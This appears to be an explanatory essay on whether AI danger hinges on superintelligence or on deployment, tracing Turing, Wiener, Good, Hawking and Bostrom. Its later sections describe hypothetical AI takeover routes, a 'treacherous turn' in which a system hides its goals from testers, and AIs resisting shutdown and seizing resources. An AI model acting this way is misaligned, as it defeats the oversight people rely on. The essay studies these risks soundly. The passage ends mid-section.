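# Does the danger of advanced AI depend on what systems do or on whether they become superintelligent?

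## What is meant by outcomes, thresholds and superintelligence

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would make it dangerous. Some believe the decisive danger comes with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Others believe weaker systems could cause a catastrophe just as large, or that the danger depends mainly on where people deploy AI and what they allow it to do.

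The dispute became widely known in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. In a related post, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at above 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Coxon's warning was about superintelligence, while Hubinger's, at least in the words CBS reported, was about AI. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of ability marks the point where humans lose control, because what a system can do (its capability) differs from what people put it in a position to do (its power).

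This disagreement is partly factual and partly about how people use words. An outcome is what happens in the world because of a system, such as deaths, damage or loss of human control. People who want to act before a bad outcome occurs need a threshold, which can be one of two kinds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which they treat a system as dangerous or require new safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. People who think AI becomes dangerous when it becomes superintelligent are proposing a very high capability threshold.

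### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks, but there is no generally agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 definition is autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft describes the common understanding as AI that can match human performance at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan add that none of the three makes clear whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, or an average of all people.

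*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human cognition to split general intelligence into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the score. It measures them with tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these totals now matter less than how uneven the scores were across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

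The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom reasoned that these groups can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Without this exclusion, a skeptic could argue that humanity has lived alongside superintelligences for centuries.

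The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), uses similar wording: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It now has more than 71,000 signatures. "All humans" is ambiguous. It could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and the difference is large, since a system could outperform every individual physicist and still fall far short of the physics profession as a whole. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who specializes in AI, gave CBS News an extreme example that would certainly count, a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at outperforming large groups of experts, on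 a continuum with no sharp line.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while planning grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted it to cover systems that lack many human abilities. A system could speed up science enormously by reading the literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, yet be poor at almost everything else. A leap in surveillance, with AI replacing the labor of interpreting huge amounts of data, might also qualify, depending on how it played out.

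AGI and superintelligence are therefore defined by a system's capabilities, while transformative AI is defined by its effects. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction. If a company built a superintelligence, left it on an isolated computer and never switched it on again, it would still be a superintelligence because of what it could do. It would not be transformative AI in Karnofsky's first sense, because it would not have changed the world.

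The contrast between outcomes and abilities is less clear in the details. Karnofsky found the first definition too open to judgment and added a longer one, under which AI also counts if it is *capable* of doing, unaided and at similar cost, the work that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The idle superintelligence would probably meet that definition. Fletcher and Khan describe a similar proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. In his proposal, an AI passes an "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and transformative AI has arrived once AI passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. These additions make the idea easier to test, but they replace an outcome with an ability. A definition based purely on outcomes is harder to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*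 (2019), a comparison of earlier definitions, concludes that it is "far from obvious" what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to.

### Three kinds of AGI definition and their weaknesses

Definitions of AGI also differ in whether they describe a system or its results. Narayanan and Kapoor sort them into three groups, based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behavior in controlled settings. They think all three groups fail because their criteria are either too strict or too weak.

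They give OpenAI's 2018 wording as an example of an impact definition. They like its aim, since AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would clearly matter. But they point out that it describes the state of the world, so no laboratory can tell whether a system meets it by testing the system in isolation. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on patients. If society refuses, as they think it should, the system cannot do the job however able it is. People can therefore judge whether the definition has been met only after businesses and institutions have had time to adopt the technology, which they think takes decades.

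Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system understands cause and effect, reasons, plans and learns new skills as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe any of this, so they use behavior as a proxy. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is the best-known example, but engineers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internal workings the testers hoped for. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so a warning based on such a definition would come too late.

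The remaining group, which includes most definitions, relies on test scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to judge whether machines have matched humans. Once a test becomes the goal, developers build systems that do well on it but may not be much use outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their own score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

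How much these objections matter depends on what the definition is for. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on broad economic effects, which need thousands of firms to change how they work. Harm can require less, because an attack may need to work only once, while a customer-service product has to work reliably in many places before it changes an economy. A laboratory test that doesn't predict effects on employment could still show that a system can do something dangerous.

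### Severe disasters and existential catastrophes

Warnings about AI also fail to distinguish between outcomes of very different size. A severe disaster may kill millions of people and still leave the survivors able to rebuild. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape or recover its future. The two differ in permanence more than in the number of deaths. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if societies recovered. A regime that used AI to make its rule permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people.

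The petition's organizers list economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, national security risks and potential human extinction in one sentence. Only extinction is clearly existential, though disempowerment would be too if humans could never reverse it. Hubinger's figure is about extinction. Tegmark told CBS News that an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots would bring a chance "way above 50%" of losing control within a few decades. Whether that loss would be existential depends on whether people could regain control. Evidence that existing systems do damage is directly relevant to the risk of disasters, but a further argument is needed to show a risk of permanent loss.

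### Necessary, sufficient, or a warning line

With existential catastrophe as the outcome in question, the statement that superintelligence is the danger can mean three separate things.

Saying that the danger of advanced AI depends on superintelligence can mean that superintelligence is *necessary*, so that no AI short of it could cause an existential catastrophe. This is a strong claim, because a single credible route from a weaker system to extinction would refute it, even if that route were unlikely.

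The claim that the danger depends on superintelligence can mean that superintelligence is *sufficient*, meaning that once it exists, an existential catastrophe follows unless something prevents it. Most of the argument is over whether and how the catastrophe could be prevented. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that companies cannot align or control even their present systems, meaning they cannot make the systems reliably pursue the intended goals. He adds that success would also be dangerous, because superintelligences would then obey "a tiny handful of people". The petition's signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported doing so.

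Or it can mean that superintelligence is a *warning line*, and that people would recognize when it was reached in time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such clear event for AGI. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists could not doubt whether they had succeeded, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the main families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person chose and scored the definitions, using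 sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise shows that different definitions can give different verdicts but is weak evidence about today's models.

Companies also have a financial stake in whether AGI has been reached. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, and court filings in which Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. AGI is a poor warning threshold if companies can declare it, postpone it or dispute it in court. Superintelligence might be easier to recognize, since it is harder to dispute that a system beats everyone at nearly everything than that it roughly equals an ordinary adult. But by the time it is that obvious, the warning may come too late to be useful.

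A person can hold one of these claims without the others. A virologist, for example, might be convinced that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity unless its makers first solved problems that nobody has solved. The same virologist might think that a far weaker system, expert only in biology, could help a small group end humanity by releasing several engineered pathogens. The virologist might also expect progress to be so gradual and uneven that nobody could name the day superintelligence arrived. This person accepts that superintelligence is sufficient, but denies that it is necessary or that it offers a warning line.

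The claim that superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe is the reason to ban it. But a ban would prevent every existential catastrophe caused by AI only if superintelligence were also necessary for one, and officials could enforce it only if they could tell which projects were approaching the threshold.

### "Super intelligence" in American official texts

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, much broader meaning in the United States. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as federal law already defines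 artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers ordinary systems in use today, whether or not they surpass humans at anything.

The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not change any statute or earlier document. An agency's August and October reports may therefore use different words for the same technology. On the day of the order, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord sets out voluntary controls and audits for the advanced models that companies are training and deploying now. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses "superintelligence" in something like Bostrom's sense. A reader who applied the order's terminology to that bill would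 mistake it for a ban on all AI.

The meaning may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will make the term mandatory, but the agency gave no immediate details and a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking. If the term becomes mandatory, the broad usage will spread from government documents into company filings. For now, the spelling is a partial clue to which meaning is intended, because federal agencies write two words and researchers nearly always write one.

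## What Turing, Wiener, Good and Hawking warned about

People who warn about superintelligence often quote Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Stephen Hawking together, but they worried about different things. Turing and Good, mathematicians who worked with early computers, expected the turning point to come when machines surpassed people. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described disasters that machines could cause without being more intelligent than people. Hawking, a physicist, described both kinds of danger, once in the same sentence.

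### Turing on machines taking control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He described how computers might learn and improve, and concluded that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes the passage as an early account of a rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

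Turing's argument in this passage depends entirely on the machines' ability. He does not suppose that anyone gives them a bad purpose or puts them in charge of anything. This leaves a gap, because a machine that only answered questions could surpass everyone in ability without controlling anything.

Turing allowed for a milder result in another 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?* In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Humans may keep control in this scenario, unlike in his other talk, and neither passage predicts extinction.

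### Wiener's bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed a belief he thought most of the public held, that a machine can do only what people put into it and so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a set of IBM checkers programs that reviewed their past games and changed how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy in the endgame.

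A person could in principle work out why such a program chose each move. Wiener worried that the explanation would come too late to prevent harm, because the machine acts much faster than people can study it. He thought this was true even of machines that "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

Wiener's example is a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. He describes it in one sentence, so the weekly figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the factory makes 25,000 bottles a week and customers buy all of them. The owner wants profit and the program maximizes output, but nobody can tell the two goals apart while the bottles sell. Then demand collapses. The factory keeps running because its program doesn't take sales into account. The owner could switch it off at any moment but doesn't know there is a reason to. In Wiener's version, the owner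 is bankrupt by the time he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. At the invented rate, the factory would have made about 650,000 unsellable bottles in that time. An owner who saw sales figures every week could have stopped the same program, with the same faulty goal, after 25,000 unsold bottles.

The factory's intelligence makes no difference here. The loss occurs because the goal only resembled what the owner wanted, and the information arrived too late to prevent irreversible damage. Wiener wrote similarly that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

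Wiener applied the same reasoning to war, where the losses would be far greater than a bankrupt bottle factory. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. It need be no cleverer than the machine in the factory, and the outcome is worse because someone has given it control of weapons. The example is clear evidence that Wiener did not think a disaster required superintelligence. It is less clear evidence about existential catastrophe, since the loss he names is a nation and not humanity.

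Wiener also thought intelligence mattered. In the same article he compared the problem to slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He wrote that as machines reached a higher psychological level, the machine dominance that the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen in the nineteenth century would come "nearer and nearer". He was describing a danger that grows with ability and has no particular starting point.

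In a 1949 passage that Vice quotes, Wiener also warned that "every degree of independence we give the machine" is a degree of possible defiance. People choose how much independence to give machines, so this warning is the part of his thinking closest to the present-day view that danger depends on deployment.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that the turning point would come when machines reached a certain level of ability. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any person could. Good thought that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded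 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument relies only on a machine's skill at designing machines, though his definition of ultraintelligence covers every intellectual activity. A system that beat every engineer at designing computers but was hopeless at law or poetry could start the same process, so the explosion might begin before anyone had built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The argument also assumes that each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder to find.

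Good had reached this conclusion over several years. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the explosion would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why he expected such a sudden jump. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, he thought, but one with the potential of a baby Isaac Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and even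 that very large artificial brains might become impossible to organize, but he doubted both.

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on" building an ultraintelligent machine early, though people usually quote the paper as a warning. Good based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Some versions of the famous passage leave out the condition that the machine be docile. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, the sentence ends at the last invention people need ever make, which makes the promise unconditional.

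Good said more about the condition in a 1970 paper, also in Muehlhauser's timeline. To those who suggested being ready to switch off the power, he replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well and later replace them with robots. People therefore had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Good thus explained how an able machine could gain power through people who take its advice, which Turing's passage does not. In Good's account, ability causes the explosion, and motivation determines whether it becomes a catastrophe. Bostrom later developed this argument into the best-known case for treating superintelligence as the point of danger.

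### Hawking's 2014 article and BBC interview

Hawking wrote his warning of May 1, 2014, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Cosmic Quest*, Naff credits Tegmark with rallying the group. The text is slightly older than that date, because Wei quotes it in a blog post of April 22, *We should take Skynet seriously*.

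Prompted by *Transcendence*, a new film about a superintelligent machine, Hawking and his co-authors sorted the dangers of AI by time. In the near term, militaries were considering weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation. Further ahead, they cited Good's idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. They addressed both sides of the present dispute when they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on "who controls it" and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

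The first half of that sentence is about people, such as a government with autonomous weapons or the owner of an automated industry, and applies to systems of any intelligence. The second half is about the systems themselves. The authors do not say when one danger would replace the other, or whether both could exist at once. They imagine advanced AI outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that nobody understands, but these abilities need not arrive together. A system that could only invent weapons might stay entirely under its owner's control, and the owner could still use it to kill millions of people.

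Hawking said in an interview that aired on December 2, 2014, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. In the fuller quotation in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he first says that the primitive forms of AI already in use had proved very useful, and his warning is about full AI, which did not yet exist.

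Hawking did not define "full" AI, but the BBC reported that he feared something able to "match or surpass humans". Matching humans is a lower bar than superintelligence and is closer to AGI. He feared that level because he thought such a system would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. This is essentially Good's argument. The same week, the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reported his view that AI could become a real danger if it became able to design improvements to itself. He compared computers, which double their speed and memory every 18 months, with genetic engineering, which would take about 18 years to show any benefit in people. The comparison supports his claim that computers change faster than humans do, but it does not show that a computer could redesign itself.

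The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", but agreed that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than humans would help, ignore or destroy them.

### "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence"

Hawking's best-known sentence about AI comes from a public question session on Reddit. Users began submitting questions on July 27, 2015, and the site had his answers by October 8, according to the archived introduction to *Science AMA Series* (Hawking, 2015). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the answers about AI four days later.

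A teacher of AI told Hawking that the real danger was the unpredictable behavior of complicated software, which has no motives and optimizes a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the issue. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with human goals. He compared humanity to ants, since a person in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

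Hawking's sentence corrects the idea that a machine would have to hate people to harm them, but it doesn't specify how much competence is dangerous. Hawking was writing about superintelligence, yet Wiener's factory ruined its owner just by being competent at making bottles. The dam builder in the ant comparison also needs more than intelligence to flood the anthill, because the project takes money and machinery, which the builder controls. A superintelligence on an isolated computer would be competent but would lack those resources.

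Hawking addressed that gap in another answer. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he wrote that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. This is a reason to expect a very capable system to seek power, but not to expect it to get any. Hawking's phrase "isn't malice" also refers only to malice in the machine. A malicious person with a competent machine would still be dangerous, as Hawking and his co-authors had recognized when they wrote about who controls AI.

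Another questioner asked how intelligent people could safely let AI become. Hawking drew the line at AI that is better than humans at AI design, because it could then improve itself without human help. That might produce machines whose intelligence exceeded ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Like the weakest version of Good's argument, he defined the line by skill at one task. He told a recent AI graduate that he was talking about future systems, not current ones, and that nobody knew when they would arrive. His answer on unemployment did not depend on machine intelligence. He wrote that if machines produced everything, people would live in luxury or poverty depending on how the machines' owners shared the wealth.

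### Autonomous weapons and the 2018 book

Hawking's concern about autonomous weapons did not depend on superintelligence either. In July 2015 he signed a letter urging a ban on them, along with Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers. In a speech on October 19, 2016, he named autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many" as dangers, separately from the possibility that AI would develop a will of its own (University of Cambridge, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*). He warned about autonomous weapons again at a conference in Lisbon in November 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

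Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, was published on October 16, 2018, after his death. In the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* he asks whether people want cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to criminals and terrorists. He also recalls the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which computerized trading systems caused, and asks what a similar crash would look like in defense. Those systems were nowhere near human intelligence, but they were fast and people had given them authority to trade, so this worry is much the same as Wiener's about the button. Hawking then links it to his other concern by asking whether people should arm AI systems at all, given the doubts about keeping long-term control of more advanced ones.

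Much of the chapter repeats Hawking's earlier statements, so a quotation dated 2018 may be several years older. For example, the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* includes the sentence about competence, which was three years old by then.

| Idea in the 2018 chapter | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| The short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, the long-term impact on whether anyone can | Article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, in circulation by April 22, 2014 |
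| AI would take off on its own and redesign itself | BBC interview, December 2, 2014 |
| The risk is competence, not malice | Reddit answers, October 8, 2015 |
| AI that is better than humans at AI design may cause an intelligence explosion | Reddit answers, October 8, 2015 |
| AI could develop a will of its own | Cambridge speech, October 19, 2016 |

Even the opposing view in Hawking's chapter seems to come from the 2014 BBC report. He writes that others believe humans can command the rate of technology "for a decently long time", which is very close to what Carpenter said.

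### The objection that Hawking was an outsider

Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) asked whether doomsday headlines could substitute for deep knowledge of a subject, and cited the science writer Michael Brooks, who found Hawking's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". Hawking was a physicist, and his warnings about superintelligence were not based on anything an existing system had done. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, raised a related objection in a discussion with Tegmark, arguing that it is too early to research ways of controlling a superintelligence because nobody knows what form it would take. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to avoid thinking about it.

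The complaint that these people lacked expertise is weak. Russell, who co-signed the 2014 article, co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, which more than 1,300 universities use, according to the publisher's note in his *Human Compatible*. Turing and Good were early computer scientists, and Wiener based his argument on checkers programs that people had played against. But Russell's signature shows only that the argument had support within the field, and the other three signatories in 2014 were physicists.

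The complaint about evidence is stronger. Hawking's defenders can reply that he said only what would follow if AI surpassed humans and its goals conflicted with theirs, which evidence about the systems of 2015 could neither confirm nor refute. An engineer can likewise say that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried. But the engineer relies on tests of steel, while Hawking relied on Good's reasoning and on comparisons with ants and snails. His argument was a good reason to study the problem, but it couldn't show how probable the catastrophe was.

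Mark Bishop, an AI researcher and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied to Hawking's BBC interview in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He argued that computers would never replicate all human cognitive faculties, but he agreed with Hawking that AI might threaten humanity's future. He thought even limited machines might do so, because poorly designed autonomous weapons could rapidly escalate a dangerous situation when opposing sides used them against each other. His prediction about computers looks less secure now than it did in 2014, but his warning does not depend on it. He cited no case of such escalation, so his warning, like Hawking's, was conditional, but its condition was much closer to being met.

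## The view that superintelligence is the point of danger

The present-day case for treating superintelligence as the point of danger comes mostly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Good had argued that machines able to design better machines would soon surpass people in intelligence, and that the outcome would then depend on the machines' motives. Bostrom tried to explain why those motives might well be dangerous, and why people might not discover this until they could no longer do anything about it.

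### From almost any goal to a takeover

Two of the book's premises had already appeared in Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. If the thesis is right, a highly capable system won't necessarily have good goals.

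Some researchers find this implausible. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told an interviewer that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). She may be right about the systems that companies build, but the thesis concerns what is possible. It would be false only if high intelligence forced a system to adopt good goals.

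The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give a system many of the same intermediate goals. It is close to the point about survival and resources that Hawking later took from Omohundro. The grass counter has a reason to stop people switching it off or giving it a different goal, because either would end the count. More computers, energy and land would help it count more reliably, so it would also have a reason to seek resources that people are using.

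In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He concluded that if a system's desires were picked at random, we should put the chance that it would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources at no more than 50%. Critics reply that his models leave out actions comparable to those on Bostrom's list, which matter because they put a system in a better position to pursue its goals later. So nobody has shown that almost any goal would give a system these incentives. The weaker claim, that many long-term and ambitious goals would, is enough for a warning but not for a confident prediction.

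A system with a reason to seize resources is harmless if it can't seize them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, therefore includes a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including humans. This premise is the hardest to defend, because a superintelligence running in a data center starts with no physical means of its own.

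### The decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that a single project might get so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could stop its system. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination.

The advantage of a lead depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose, for illustration, that one laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year on some measure, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as able as its rivals' systems. If AI begins to improve itself and ability doubles every week, it doubles 26 times in six months, and the leader's system is about 67 million times as able. A lead that would have been a commercial advantage could then be decisive.

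Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many separate mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it.

Participants in an online reading group on the book tried to work out how large the advantage would have to be (Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, because the team could concentrate on a small but crucial target, such as armed forces, or steal what it could not produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output,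 and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal the world's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such progress.

The group also looked for historical cases, and one member cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from diseases, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the fighting ended. Human allies make the premise about physical means more believable,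 since they could supply the means. But a takeover would then depend on how many people and institutions would act on an AI's advice, which is not a fact about its intelligence.

### Why good behavior in weak systems may prove little

Bostrom's best-known addition to Good's argument is the treacherous turn, the idea that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from his book on the website of Manchester University in Indiana, describes a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then develops a much more general system, tests it in isolation and finds that it behaves better as its intelligence grows. The group releases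 the system, and it turns on them.

A system could stop cooperating with people without its goals changing. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, explains this shift through incentives. While a system is weak, cooperating and trading with people serves its goals better than fighting them. Once it can achieve those goals by force, or resist being shut down, cooperation may no longer be its best option.

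Bostrom describes a version that involves no deception at first. Developers give a system the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do this is to be helpful, charming and profitable, so the system behaves that way. Then it becomes able to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Testing the earlier system for lying would not have revealed a problem, because it was not yet hiding anything.

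Another example with invented numbers shows the effect on the value of testing. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new system would turn on them once it was strong enough, and it passes all ten tests they run. If a dangerous system would pass every test just as a safe one would, the chance stays at 10%. But if each test has a 20% chance of exposing a dangerous system, such a system would pass all ten only about 11% of the time, and the chance that the new system is dangerous falls to about 1.2%.

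The main question is therefore whether a system could become good at hiding its goals before a failed attempt to hide them exposed it. Bostrom has no direct evidence on this. His story shows that a system with a clean record could still cause a disaster, but it doesn't show that the record is worthless as evidence of safety.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first critical try

Bostrom treats catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, are more confident. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone would die if any group anywhere built a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*).

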